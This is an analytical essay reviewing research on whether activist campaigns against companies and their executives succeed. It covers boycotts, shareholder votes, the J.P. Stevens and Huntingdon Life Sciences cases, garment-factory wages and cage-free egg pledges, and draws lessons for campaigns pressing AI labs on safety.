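Token responses may have consequences the company did not intend. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) tracked 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009, recording when each first published a social responsibility report and when it first set up a board committee on the subject. Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to take these steps, which McDonnell and colleagues regard as mainly defensive.

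Both measures can help the next group of activists. To write a report, employees have to collect information about the company's conduct, and outsiders can then quote it back to the company. A committee makes particular directors responsible for the subject, and they have a reason to take complaints seriously because they can be blamed if something goes wrong.

Nike is the main example. Activists criticized it for years over sweatshops, and it long said that it did not control factories it did not own. After protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, Nike adopted a code of conduct and audited its factories over 600 times in five years. In 2001, it started publishing an annual report on social responsibility and set up a committee of four independent directors. It also agreed to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders submitted over two decades. These changes do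 not show whether factory workers were better off.

To see whether other companies had become more open, McDonnell and colleagues looked at how they handled shareholder proposals on social issues. A company can agree to a proposal, in which case its sponsors withdraw it. It can let shareholders vote. Or it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude the proposal. With P agreements, N attempts at exclusion and V proposals in a year, the company's score is

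- P(P − N) ÷ V² if there are more agreements than attempts at exclusion,
- N(P − N) ÷ V² if there are fewer,
- 0 if the numbers are equal.

A company that agrees to every proposal scores 1, and one that tries to exclude every proposal scores −1. If it receives ten proposals, agrees to five, tries to exclude one and lets shareholders vote on the other four, it scores 0.2.

McDonnell and colleagues matched companies that adopted a report or committee with similar companies that had not, and found that the adopters became more receptive. This was probably not only because companies granted requests for reports. Activists submitted 194 proposals asking for a report or for more detail in one, but only three companies published their first report in the year after such a request.

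However, the score can rise without any concession. A company that used to fight every proposal and now lets shareholders vote on all of them moves from −1 to 0. Allowing a vote carries little risk, because of 1,181 proposals submitted to 250 of the largest American companies between 2006 and 2014, only four won a majority, and almost none would have been binding. The score also did not track whether companies that agreed to a proposal did what they had agreed to do.

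Alternatively, a new chief executive who wanted better relations with critics might both set up a committee and become less resistant to shareholder proposals, without the first causing the second. Matching companies on their size, performance and reputation cannot rule that out. McDonnell and colleagues also acknowledge that companies that became more open to shareholder proposals may later have restricted access again because they attracted more of them.

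Pressure also does not reliably make companies less resistant. In the same data, the most resistant companies faced the most boycotts and shareholder proposals. They were also larger and more often in the news, which may explain why activists targeted them more. Still, the pattern does not fit well with Baron and Diermeier's prediction that activists put the most pressure on companies likely to respond.

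The data therefore support a modest version of the foothold idea. Pressure led companies to create reports and committees, and companies that had them were more receptive to later activists. There is no comparable evidence that these companies then behaved better.

Encouragingly, though, no company in the sample that adopted the reports or the committees gave them up during the study. A lab's safety policy could similarly give critics a published standard to hold the lab to, and a board safety committee could give them named directors to question. But a policy that the lab can rewrite at will may not last as well as the reports and committees did.

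Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* reports King's finding that shareholder activism affects a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts do. Analysts seem to assume that shareholders know the company from the inside. Shareholder proposals might therefore trouble Anthropic even though its founders can outvote its public investors on almost everything.

### The campaigns that are missing

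The number of boycotts researchers find depends partly on which newspapers they search. King found 133 in five newspapers. McDonnell and King searched the same years, added USA Today and found 195. Other differences in method may explain part of the gap, but neither number can be close to a full count. The protest data come from a single newspaper. The researchers checked six sample years and found that the Wall Street Journal had reported only 6% of the protests against companies that the New York Times had covered.

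Boycotts that no newspaper covered probably failed more often. If there were two unreported boycotts for every reported one, and all of them failed, the true success rate would be about 8% instead of 25%. But some successes are also missing from the data, because a company may give in privately before anyone announces a boycott, or improve its conduct in advance to avoid one, as in Baron's model.

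Relying on news coverage can also distort comparisons between the campaigns that were covered. A protest by ten people makes the national news only if something else about it is striking, such as a famous target or a shocking accusation, while a march of thousands may be reported for its size alone. The small protests in the data are therefore unusually newsworthy in other ways, which could be why the number of protesters seemed not to affect share prices, even if turnout does matter.

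The results may also reflect how activists choose their targets. In the protest data, they tended to pick large companies that were performing poorly and had attracted protests before. The share prices of such companies might have fallen anyway. Adjusting for each company's estimated chance of becoming a target barely changed the results. However, the adjustment used only financial data and the history of protests, so it could not account for activists who had heard that a chief executive was wavering or that employees were about to revolt. If activists often act on such information, the studies will overstate the effect of a campaign on a company chosen at random.

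Most of the data also predate social media. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) counts only 213 boycotts in the six largest American newspapers from 1990 to 2007, and argues that boycotts have since become so common that they overwhelm the public and probably achieve less. Campaigns against AI labs now compete with many others for attention, so the older success rates may overstate their chances.

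The biggest gap in these studies, for campaigns against executives, is that the researchers compared companies and do not appear to have recorded whether a campaign singled out a leader. This omission could affect even King's result on media attention. If campaigns that name a chief executive receive more coverage, some of the apparent effect of coverage could be the effect of personal pressure. Alternatively, naming an executive might attract coverage but make that person more stubborn, and the average effect would not show that harm.

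Researchers could test whether naming an executive makes a difference by returning to the same newspaper articles and comparing boycotts that named one with similar boycotts that did not. Research on directors who leave boycotted companies comes closer to measuring how boycotts harm company leaders personally.

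## Evidence from campaigns that singled out directors and executives

In 1976, J.P. Stevens was the second-largest textile company in the United States and one of the most determined opponents of unions. *Organizing a Labor Law Violator*, a history of the dispute, recounts that the Textile Workers' Union had been trying to organize Stevens plants since 1963. Between 1965 and 1976, labor authorities cited Stevens for breaking federal labor law in fifteen cases, and the company paid about $1.3 million in back pay to some 300 workers. Employees at Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, voted for the union in 1974, but Stevens would not agree to a contract. According to Facing South, a labor board judge found in December 1977 that the company had been unwilling to compromise in the negotiations.

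### How the union reached Stevens through its directors

An organizer named Ray Rogers led the union's corporate campaign. The Harvard Crimson's *Ray Rogers Hits J.P. Stevens* says he treated J.P. Stevens as a group of "human personalities" who acted mainly out of self-interest. Several of them also sat on the boards of banks and insurers, or ran companies with their own reputations to protect. In 1978, three men gave up a total of five board seats.

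| Who resigned | Board | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| James Finley, chairman of Stevens | Manufacturers Hanover, a bank | Unions threatened to withdraw their money |
| David Mitchell, chairman of Avon and a Stevens director | Manufacturers Hanover | The same threat |
| David Mitchell | J.P. Stevens | Letters and calls about the connection with Stevens |
| James Finley | New York Life, an insurer | The union threatened to run rival candidates for the board |
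| R. Manning Brown, chairman of New York Life | J.P. Stevens | The same threat |

At least one of the threats was carried out. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *North Carolina textile workers win union recognition* records that an allied union local withdrew $6.4 million from Manufacturers Hanover.

The resignations did not directly benefit textile workers, but they showed other companies that a connection with Stevens could hurt them. Rogers then threatened Metropolitan Life, Stevens's largest creditor, with rival candidates. Corporate Campaign, Inc., Rogers's own organization, credits the insurer's president, Richard Shinn, with forcing Stevens to the bargaining table in September 1980. Rogers has an interest in that account, but A.H. Raskin, a veteran New York Times labor reporter quoted in Labor Educator, also thought that pressure on banks and insurers had achieved what the boycott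 and ordinary union tactics could not.

The 1980 settlement covered 3,500 workers at ten locations. Its terms included arbitration, the deduction of union dues from pay, and a 19.5% back pay settlement at Roanoke Rapids, according to the online archive DigitalNC. Stevens also agreed to extend the contract to any mill the union organized in the next 18 months (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2017). These were enforceable obligations, the highest level on the scale of outcomes, but plants with about 90% of the company's staff remained outside the union (Corporate Campaign, Inc., *The "Corporate Campaign" Strategy*). Stevens closed one of the newly unionized mills in 1982, during a general decline of the American textile industry.

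Stevens was also under pressure from continuing labor cases and a consumer boycott, and the 1979 film *Norma Rae* had made its workers' struggle famous. The union's president, Murray Finley, gave much of the credit to the workers at Roanoke Rapids, saying, "Without them, nothing would have happened."

The best evidence that the personal pressure mattered is that Stevens demanded a term requiring the union to promise not to run another corporate campaign against it, and not to try to make its directors resign or remove its executives from other companies' boards. Reporters called this the Ray Rogers clause. Stevens would have had little reason to bargain for this protection if the tactic had not hurt it. The clause also gave Stevens the kind of assurance that Schelling described, since a union, unlike a loose movement, can sign a binding promise to stop.

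### Votes against directors

In a "just vote no" campaign, investors urge other shareholders to withhold their votes from one or more directors. The directors usually keep their seats, so the vote works mainly as public criticism. *Do Boards Pay Attention when Institutional Investor Activists 'Just Vote No'?* (Woidtke, 2008) describes a study by Woidtke, Diane Del Guercio and Laura Seery of 112 such campaigns between 1990 and 2003. Most targeted large companies that were performing badly, and public pension funds were the most common sponsors.

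Within a year, 25% of the targeted companies had forced out their chief executive. The rate was 7.5% at companies with similar sales and performance, and about 2% a year among companies in general. If the targeted companies would otherwise have had the same 7.5% rate as similar companies, the campaigns account for 70% of the dismissals ((25 − 7.5) ÷ 25). The true share is probably lower, since pension funds may have campaigned where they knew the board was already losing patience with the chief executive.

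Companies changed their conduct as well as their personnel. When investors complained about performance or strategy, 31% of the companies dismissed the chief executive, and half of the rest made other strategic changes. Operating results improved among the roughly two-thirds that did one or the other. Campaigns about general governance practices did not drive this improvement.

These investors were asking directors to make the company more profitable, which is already part of a director's job. A campaign to delay an AI model asks them to give up profit, at least in the short run. The study therefore shows that directors respond to criticism even when it cannot lead to their removal, but it does not show that they would respond to a demand that costs the company money.

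Campaigns about executive pay are a narrower test, because directors can change pay without changing the business. Ertimur's *Shareholder Activism and CEO Pay* examines 134 vote-no campaigns about executive pay between 1997 and 2007. Where the chief executive's pay was excessive for the company, it fell by $7.3 million after a campaign.

Campaigns by outside advocacy groups seem to threaten chief executives much less. *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) examined more than 30,000 such campaigns against American companies from 2011 to 2023. Chief executives of targeted companies were 11% more likely to lose their jobs, and executive pay was 3% lower. If the usual risk of dismissal is 2% a year, an 11% increase raises it to about 2.2%, or one extra dismissal a year for about every 450 chief executives. Few leaders would change a strategy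 they believed in to avoid such a small increase in risk.

Selmani Herab tested whether the campaigns were the cause by using state laws that make it harder for companies to silence critics with baseless lawsuits. These laws should lead to more campaigns for reasons unrelated to how well a company is run. Dismissals rose and pay fell in this test too. But the laws also protect other critics, such as journalists and former employees, so advocacy groups may not be the only cause.

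Targeted companies were also more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental measures. This could eventually affect conduct, depending on who chooses the measures and how easy they are to meet. For example, a lab that paid its chief executive a bonus for publishing safety reports could end up publishing more of them without becoming safer.

### Who leaves after a boycott

Directors can also respond to a campaign by leaving. *Take a Stand or Keep Your Seat* (McDonnell and Cobb, 2019) linked boycotts from 2000 to 2014 with departures from the boards of the boycotted companies. Director turnover rose by about 7%, with no such increase at similar companies that were not boycotted, according to strategy+business' *Boycotts unsettle boards* (2021). That article puts the sample at 102 boycotts, after McDonnell and Cobb dropped some for lack of data. Stanford Social Innovation Review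 reports 120 boycotts and turnover 30% higher than at companies without a boycott.

McDonnell and Cobb counted only voluntary departures and used directors' political donations to estimate their views. Directors were more likely to leave after a boycott that matched their own politics, whether liberal or conservative, and the effect was much larger among conservatives. Donations are a rough measure of what someone thinks about a particular dispute, but the pattern suggests that boycotts can drive out the directors most likely to agree with the campaigners. McDonnell called this "one of the most frightening findings".

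Neither the study nor the two accounts of it report whether the companies' conduct changed after the departures. A resignation might embarrass the remaining directors into acting or leave the board more united against the campaign. If a safety-minded director at Anthropic or OpenAI resigned in protest, campaigners would get a news story, but that director could no longer vote on the next release.

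Campaigns may cause fewer directors to resign at AI labs than at other companies, because boycotts led directors to quit only when the share price fell and the criticism came as a surprise. Anyone who joins the board of a frontier lab today has already heard that its technology may be dangerous. New information, such as evidence that executives hid an incident, would be more likely to make a director leave than another warning about extinction.

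The #MeToo movement put unusually personal pressure on powerful people, and it too has left better evidence about departures than about conduct. *Reputation, Exposure, and Exit* (Baharad, Eckstein and colleagues, 2026) compares American companies before and after the revelations about the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017. Resignations rose more at companies that had previously filed more regulatory notices of changes among directors and senior executives. Baharad and colleagues treat these filings as a sign of exposure to public scrutiny, but the filings also record turnover itself, so these may simply have been companies that people left more readily. Companies rarely have to explain why someone left, so the data cannot show how many departures involved misconduct, or whether the workplaces became safer.

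Companies can also appoint new directors as a substitute for wider change. *Diversity Tokenism* examined 4,078 Black Lives Matter protests in 636 American counties from 2014 to 2021. Companies based near the protests added Black directors, but these largely replaced directors from other minorities, and the makeup of executives and ordinary employees did not change consistently. Diversity rating agencies rewarded the new appointments anyway. Whether OpenAI's appointment of Christiano to its foundation's board is also a substitute for wider change depends on what the board does next.

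### Bad press about a leader's pay

For decades, newspapers have criticized chief executives by name over their pay, so this coverage is a useful test of the effects of personal embarrassment. *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation* (Core, Guay and Larcker, 2008) collected more than 11,000 articles about executive pay from 1994 to 2002. A computer search classed an article as negative if words such as "lavish" or "overpaid" appeared near a reference to the executive. The paper defined excess pay as the difference between an executive's pay and what a company of that size, growth and performance would normally offer.

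Core and colleagues found no effect of negative coverage on executives' excess pay once they allowed for the tendency of very high pay to fall anyway. Executives with more negative coverage did see their excess pay fall over the next two years, but this can happen without anyone acting on the criticism. Suppose an executive who normally earns $5 million gets a special stock grant that raises one year's pay to $20 million. Newspapers complain, and the next year pay returns to $5 million. Criticism appears to have cut it by three-quarters, but it would have fallen anyway because the grant was a one-off. The study also found no effect on whether executives left or on how much they made by cashing in stock options.

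Press criticism of executive pay was not very precise. Thomas Siebel, who ran the software company Siebel Systems, was the subject of 65 negative articles after a year in which he took no pay but cashed in options he had received earlier. Greg Reyes of Brocade Communications received about $370 million in 2001 and no negative articles. Core and colleagues suggest that executives may be able to dismiss criticism as sensational when so much of it is misdirected. Alternatively, badly run companies may both overpay and ignore outsiders, or some boards may keep pay down in advance to avoid bad press, which would hide part of the coverage's effect.

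A later study, Kuhnen and Niessen's *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation*, did find a response. It examines 1992 to 2008, when stock options were the most criticized part of executives' pay. Companies granted fewer options after more negative coverage, but they made up the difference with salary, bonuses and restricted stock, so total pay did not change. The shift was larger where executives and boards had more reason to worry about their reputations. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Public Outrage Affects CEO Pay*, this included companies with younger chief executives.

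Leaders who cared about their image responded to embarrassment by changing the part of their pay that drew complaints while keeping the money. The change also tied their pay less closely to the company's share price, which critics of undeserved pay presumably did not want. An AI lab could respond similarly by dropping a phrase, a product name or an unpopular policy while continuing its research as before.

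By contrast, a $7.3 million pay cut followed vote-no campaigns. Shareholders ran those campaigns, targeting directors who could change the pay and focusing on one decision. However, pay that was unusually high when the campaign began might have fallen anyway, as it did in Core and colleagues' data, so the campaigns may not have caused all of the cut.

### Leaders who already half agree

The formula in the second section left out a leader's own convictions. *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure for social activists* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) came closer to measuring them by using chief executives' political donations. It examined when employees of major American companies formed lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender groups between 1985 and 2004, when joining one could be risky. Employees were more likely to form a group if the chief executive's donations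 went to liberals. The chief executive's politics mattered more when the executive was powerful, when the workplace was conservative and when the movement was young.

The study provides evidence about when employees dare to organize, but it did not measure whether the company then met their demands. It does suggest another reason Anthropic attracts so many protests and internal petitions about safety, which is that activists may target companies they expect to listen, even if those companies don't change anything as a result.

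Later work by Briscoe and others suggests that employees' politics may be a better guide to a company's behavior than the chief executive's. *Companies' political leanings influence engagement with activists* (2019) reports that companies with liberal-leaning employees were more likely to work with activists of all kinds. Penn State describes a related analysis of 1.4 million political donations by employees of the 500 largest American companies. In that analysis, employees' politics predicted a company's social responsibility work better than the politics of the chief executive or the top managers.

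This could be because employees push the company, or because people choose employers they already agree with. Either way, a campaign that embarrasses the chief executive but offends the staff may lose more than it gains. OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023, and some of the people who could press the labs most effectively for safety are their own employees. Confronting a leader in public can help those employees by raising the subject, or it can force them to defend a colleague.

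### From confrontation to violence

The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS) is the extreme case of pressure on individuals. HLS was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other businesses. In 1997 a television program showed some of its staff mistreating dogs. Two years later activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which aimed to close the company.

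Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) and people acting in its name pressured employees of Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS), and then employees of its lenders, insurers, investors and customers. Some of the protest was lawful, but some supporters used threats and violence. In 2001, attackers assaulted HLS's managing director, Brian Cass.

Many business partners dropped HLS, because losing one client was less trouble for a bank or an insurer than dealing with the campaign. HLS came close to collapse in 2001 when its bank withdrew, but an American investment firm refinanced it. The British government later arranged banking and insurance that private companies would no longer provide. HLS moved its legal home to the United States, where the New York Stock Exchange postponed its listing in 2005. It kept testing on animals throughout the campaign and was still in business when the campaign ended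 in 2014.

Governments acted against the campaigners instead of the company. In 2005, the British Parliament created new offenses to protect animal research organizations and the businesses that deal with them. A US jury convicted SHAC's American organization and six activists in 2006, and Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act later that year. In 2009, a British court sentenced seven people to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail.

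SHAC therefore won dozens of small concessions from secondary targets but ended with severe backlash. The campaign also showed that isolating a company has limits. Once officials decided that the attack on HLS threatened medical research and public order, they replaced some of what the company had lost. A government that considered a frontier lab important to national security would have at least as much reason to do the same.

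Anti-fur activists have had more success pressuring leaders. The Coalition to Abolish the Fur Trade has demonstrated at fashion executives' homes as well as at shops, offices and events. After the group campaigned against Marc Jacobs, the fashion brand said it did not use or sell fur and would not in the future. Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue*, said in 2025 that it would no longer feature new animal fur in its editorial content or advertising, except for by-products of subsistence and Indigenous practices.

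The wording of these statements helps show how much the campaign achieved. Marc Jacobs described its existing practice as well as making a promise, so the brand may have given up little beyond the option of returning to fur. Condé Nast restricted what its magazines can print, and readers can check the magazines for compliance.

The fashion industry was also already moving away from fur. Gucci announced that it would stop using it in 2017 and Prada in 2019, and the luxury group Kering extended a ban to all its brands in 2021. *Elle*, a competitor of *Vogue*, stopped showing fur the same year. The home demonstrations may have determined when a late company joined the others, but they took place alongside many protests elsewhere, so nobody can say whether protesting at homes made any difference.

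### How targets learn to fight back

Campaigns against individuals can lose their effect as targets learn from one another. In *Fighting Back* (1993), James Jasper and Jane Poulsen studied three campaigns against animal experiments by particular scientists at New York institutions. Protesters stopped experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History in the 1970s, and in 1988 a researcher at Cornell's medical college gave up a federal grant for experiments on cats. The third campaign, against research on monkeys at New York University, failed.

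Jasper and Poulsen explain the difference partly by what the targets did. Some institutions were vulnerable before the protests began, for example because their experiments were hard to justify to the public. Some also made mistakes, such as ignoring critics or giving inconsistent answers, which gave protesters new material. By the time activists reached New York University, researchers had organized to support one another and learned how to respond. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that early victories are a poor predictor of later ones.

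Frontier labs have large communications teams and can watch how each other's leaders handle protests, so campaigners who rely on executives making mistakes should expect fewer mistakes each year. For example, an executive who meets a hunger striker for ten minutes may avoid appearing callous without changing anything the lab does.

### What the person can grant

The individuals who gave in most readily had little to lose by doing what campaigners asked. David Mitchell could leave the Stevens board and still run Avon. An insurer could drop HLS and keep its other clients, and a magazine publisher could stop printing pictures of fur. So modest personal discomfort was enough to change their minds.

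HLS's managers had no such option. The company's business was animal testing, so meeting SHAC's demand would have ended both the company and their jobs. Closure would not have been a sensible choice for HLS however much worse the pressure made Cass's life. Stevens was in between. It had fought the union for 17 years, but it could afford a contract for about a tenth of its workers, and the union would promise peace in return.

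Small concessions from individuals can therefore add up to a larger one only if the targeted company can survive making it. A leader who believes that a lab cannot compete without RSI would see Callender's demand as closer to SHAC's than to the textile union's.

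## Whether promises were kept in garment factories and egg farms

Kathie Lee Gifford, an American talk-show host, lent her name to a line of clothes at Walmart. In April 1996, Charles Kernaghan of the National Labor Committee, a small labor-rights group, told Congress that children in Honduras were sewing the clothes. Gifford angrily denied responsibility on television, but within weeks she called for factory inspections. That August she stood with President Clinton as he announced a partnership of clothing companies, unions and human rights groups that would write a code of conduct.

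Gifford owned no factories, so supporting inspections protected her name at other people's expense. In 1999, Kernaghan's group reported abuses at a factory in El Salvador that supplied her clothing line.

Phil Knight, Nike's co-founder and controlling shareholder, held out longer. Newspaper columnists attacked him by name, and the filmmaker Michael Moore questioned him on camera about Nike's Indonesian factories. In a May 1998 speech, Knight acknowledged that Nike's product had become synonymous with "slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse." He promised a minimum age of 18 in shoe factories and 16 in clothing factories, American indoor air standards, and a role for outside groups in monitoring. He did not promise higher wages, although researchers' best evidence that the campaigns helped workers is on wages.

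### Wages in Indonesian factories

Indonesia was a major supplier to Nike, Reebok and Adidas, and its government makes every factory with more than 20 employees answer a detailed annual survey. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, used the survey to compare wages before and after the campaigns:

1. They classed plants by what they were doing in 1990. Plants counted as targeted if they made textiles, footwear or clothing and either exported or had foreign owners, because activists concentrated on those industries.
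2. They measured how much the average real wage of production workers rose at each plant between 1990 and 1996. They stopped there because a financial crisis hit Indonesia in 1997.
3. They subtracted the rise at exporting and foreign-owned plants in other industries.
4. They adjusted for the minimum wage and for differences in size, productivity and workers' education.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. If wages rose 40% at targeted plants and 25% at the others, the estimated effect of the campaigns would be 15 percentage points. That estimate is correct only if wages in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the campaigns. A boom in clothing exports, for example, could have raised wages at the targeted plants without any activism. But a boom would probably have raised skilled workers' pay too, and Harrison and Scorse found extra growth only for unskilled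 workers. The plants also did not cut other benefits to offset the higher wages.

The minimum wage doubled in real terms over the same period, after the United States threatened to withdraw tariff privileges over workers' rights. Because the minimum wage applied to every factory, Harrison and Scorse could estimate its effect separately by measuring how far each plant's 1990 wage fell below the 1996 minimum. They concluded that the minimum wage raised unskilled workers' real pay by about 25%, and that the campaigns added another 10 to 20% at targeted plants.

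The campaigns worked mainly by getting plants to obey the minimum wage law. About half of Indonesian factories paid their production workers less than the minimum on average, and the fine for doing so was about $50. When the gap between a plant's wage and the new minimum grew by 1%, a typical plant raised pay by half a percent, but a targeted exporter raised it by the full 1%. That difference accounted for all of the targeted exporters' extra wage growth. The government had set a precise standard but barely enforced it, and activists pressured companies with famous customers to comply.

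The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but the campaigns had no significant effect on unskilled employment. But among plants with at least 100 workers, exporters in the targeted industries were about 2 percentage points more likely to close each year between 1990 and 1996, when roughly 10% of all plants closed annually. The plants that stayed open hired enough workers to offset the jobs lost. Harrison and Scorse found no sign that the plants that raised wages most were the ones that closed, so the campaigns may not have caused the closures.

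The brands could also afford higher wages. In 1998, factory labor accounted for about $3.60, or 4%, of the price of a $90 Nike shoe. The cost inequality in the second section implies that a company in that position should give in to a fairly small threat.

The main wage comparison covers only plants that survived the whole period, so it overstates the gain for a typical worker who held a job in 1990. The estimates also changed between versions. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, estimated the effect of the minimum wage at 35% and that of activism at 20%, and called the campaigns a "win-win". The final article, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), compared targeted regions as well as industries, and again found large wage gains without significant job losses. But it also found lower profits and investment, and a higher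 risk of closure at smaller plants, whereas the 2004 paper had found extra closures only among large ones. The evidence that wages rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence on the exact size of the gain or its side effects.

Knight's speech cannot have caused any of this, because it came two years after the wage comparison ended. Critics had already named him by then, so personal pressure may have contributed. But the study classified plants only by industry, ownership and exports, so it cannot separate the effect of attacks on Knight from the effect of attacks on Nike.

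### What Nike's own audits found

Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT, persuaded Nike to share its factory inspection records. With Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, he analyzed audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005, the years after Knight's promises. Conditions improved at some suppliers but stayed the same or got worse at others. Monitoring alone achieved little, but factories did better where Nike also helped them schedule work and improve quality, which reduced the need for forced overtime.

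Locke and other colleagues also compared two Mexican factories that had similar audit scores. Workers at one earned more and had more say over how they worked, a difference the scores did not reflect. Locke thought brands were part of the problem because they demanded short working hours while placing late orders and insisting on fast delivery. An AI lab could create the same conflict by requiring thorough safety tests while setting a release date that leaves no time for them.

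Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied how the campaigns affected American companies between 1993 and 2000. They reported in 2011 that the campaigns had some negative effects on sales, moved share prices and damaged parts of the companies' reputations. Companies therefore had reason to fear the campaigns, but Bartley and Child did not measure conditions in the factories.

### A binding agreement in Bangladesh

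In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had inspected factories in the building without preventing the disaster.

Within weeks, global unions and mainly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Independent engineers inspected factories and published the results. Brands had to make sure suppliers could afford repairs, and had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand that broke these terms to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. They brought cases against two brands, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million toward repairs and worker safety. A rival agreement, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, attracted mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, and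 gave unions no comparable power.

Factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections by the time the original Accord ended in 2018, according to the Accord's own count. Many brands signed successor agreements in 2018 and 2021. Nike's code had also lasted, but the Accord let outsiders see which repairs were late and make the brands act.

Bangladesh may have ended up with far fewer garment jobs because of the response to Rana Plaza. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the country had 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017, than it would have had otherwise. The study used a synthetic control, a weighted average of comparison cases chosen to resemble Bangladesh before the disaster. Because the figures are shortfalls against that estimate, they don't mean that 28.3% of garment workers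 lost their jobs. They also reflect the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including both safety agreements, a large rise in the minimum wage and buyers' alarm at the disaster. Some of the missing factories were presumably too dangerous to keep open.

An experiment by the economist Laura Boudreau, published in 2024, gives clearer evidence about enforcement. Working with the Alliance, Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 factories would be pressed first to follow a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied more, and safety improved slightly, with no detectable harm to wages or employment. The Alliance was the less binding of the two agreements, so brands can evidently enforce a specific legal duty without giving unions a right to sue. Neither study shows how much the Accord's legal force added.

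### How campaigners win cage-free pledges

AI campaigners often look to cage-free egg campaigns as a model, partly because some, like Tyler Johnston, used to work on them. *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* (Klemin 2024) describes how campaigners approach a company. Klemin wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which funds the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups that The Humane League founded in 2016.

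At a meeting that September, Aaron Ross of The Humane League told executives of the French retailer Carrefour that if they refused to switch, protesters in chicken costumes would appear at stores and headquarters, and advertisements would link the brand with cruelty. They could not agree on a deadline that day, but Carrefour made the pledge a few months later and the other leading French retailers followed. According to Ross, the great majority of pledges come from negotiation, without a campaign.

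American groups had used the same approach a year earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* recounts that most of the major groups agreed for the first time on a single demand, then campaigned in one sector at a time so that each company could see its competitors giving in. McDonald's made its pledge in September 2015, and Walmart and Kroger followed in 2016. Soon more than 200 companies, including the 25 largest grocers, had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens.

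Open Philanthropy is confident that the pledges would not have happened without advocates. It is less sure that its own $3 million in grants made a difference, because "much or all of the success may have been inevitable" after the early pledges. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gathered evidence for the advocates' role in 2018. *Tactics In Practice*, by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, summarizes that evidence. Many large companies pledged soon after campaigners targeted them, some announced their pledges jointly with the campaigners, and new pledges dried up when the campaigns paused.

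Advocates mostly threatened the brand rather than its chief executive. In one exception, they made a friendly approach to an executive. McDonald's had promoted the head of its British business, which was already cage-free, to run the whole company. British advocates contacted him, and Open Philanthropy believes this contributed to the pledge. He had already seen that the change was practical, so he needed much less persuading than would an AI executive who thinks slowing down would be ruinous.

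### Counting the kept promises

According to Faunalytics, a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Campaigners check company reports, ask suppliers or rely on outside audits. A company that has switched without announcing it therefore counts as a failure, and one that exaggerates may be counted as having kept its pledge if nobody audits it.

| Deadline of the pledges | When campaigners counted | Share fulfilled |
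|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | April 2024 | 89% |
| 2024 or earlier | July 2025 | 92% |
| 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 64% |

The last row understates the fall because it includes the older pledges. The July 2025 count covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, and over 1,000 more pledges came due in 2025. If 93% of the older group had kept their pledges by February 2026, as Faunalytics reports, only about a third of the companies with a 2025 deadline had done so. Some of the others may have announced success later in 2026, after compiling their annual figures.

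The rates also count every company equally, however many eggs it buys. Suppose nine companies that each buy 1 million eggs a year keep their pledges, and a tenth company that buys 91 million does not. The fulfillment rate is 90%, but only 9% of the eggs are cage-free. A reader raised this problem with Betts (2025), who works on the alliance's report, and suggested weighting companies by the number of hens or eggs. The reader also noted that the 89% and 92% figures came from different months. Betts replied that extra work had delayed the second count, and that the rate would have risen even without the delay.

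Government figures allow a rough check for the United States. Officials estimated that the pledges made by early 2017 would require about 225 million cage-free hens, not counting organic flocks. USDA (2026) reported about 127 million such hens on July 1, 2026, or 56% of the number needed. Some of those hens supply companies that never made a pledge, so the pledges were probably even further behind. Still, the share of American hens living cage-free rose substantially, from 6% in 2015 to about 46% a decade later.

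Companies that missed the deadline blame high prices and shortages, and bird flu did disrupt supply. But none of the 37 American egg producers in a survey cited by Faunalytics expected a lasting shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026. Advocates also say that large buyers could have ordered more in advance. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* lists Kroger, which made its pledge only after a major campaign, among the companies that failed to deliver.

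### What happens to companies that go quiet

The Humane League publishes rankings that penalize companies for not reporting progress. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) describes how it ranked food manufacturers. Hershey and Campbell's entered a "Hall of Fame" for finishing the switch to cage-free eggs. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods entered a "Hall of Shame" for removing their pledges and not reporting progress. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that some companies will disclose less if critics punish partial disclosure. Ranking silent companies at the bottom makes withholding information less attractive, but only if customers or business partners notice.

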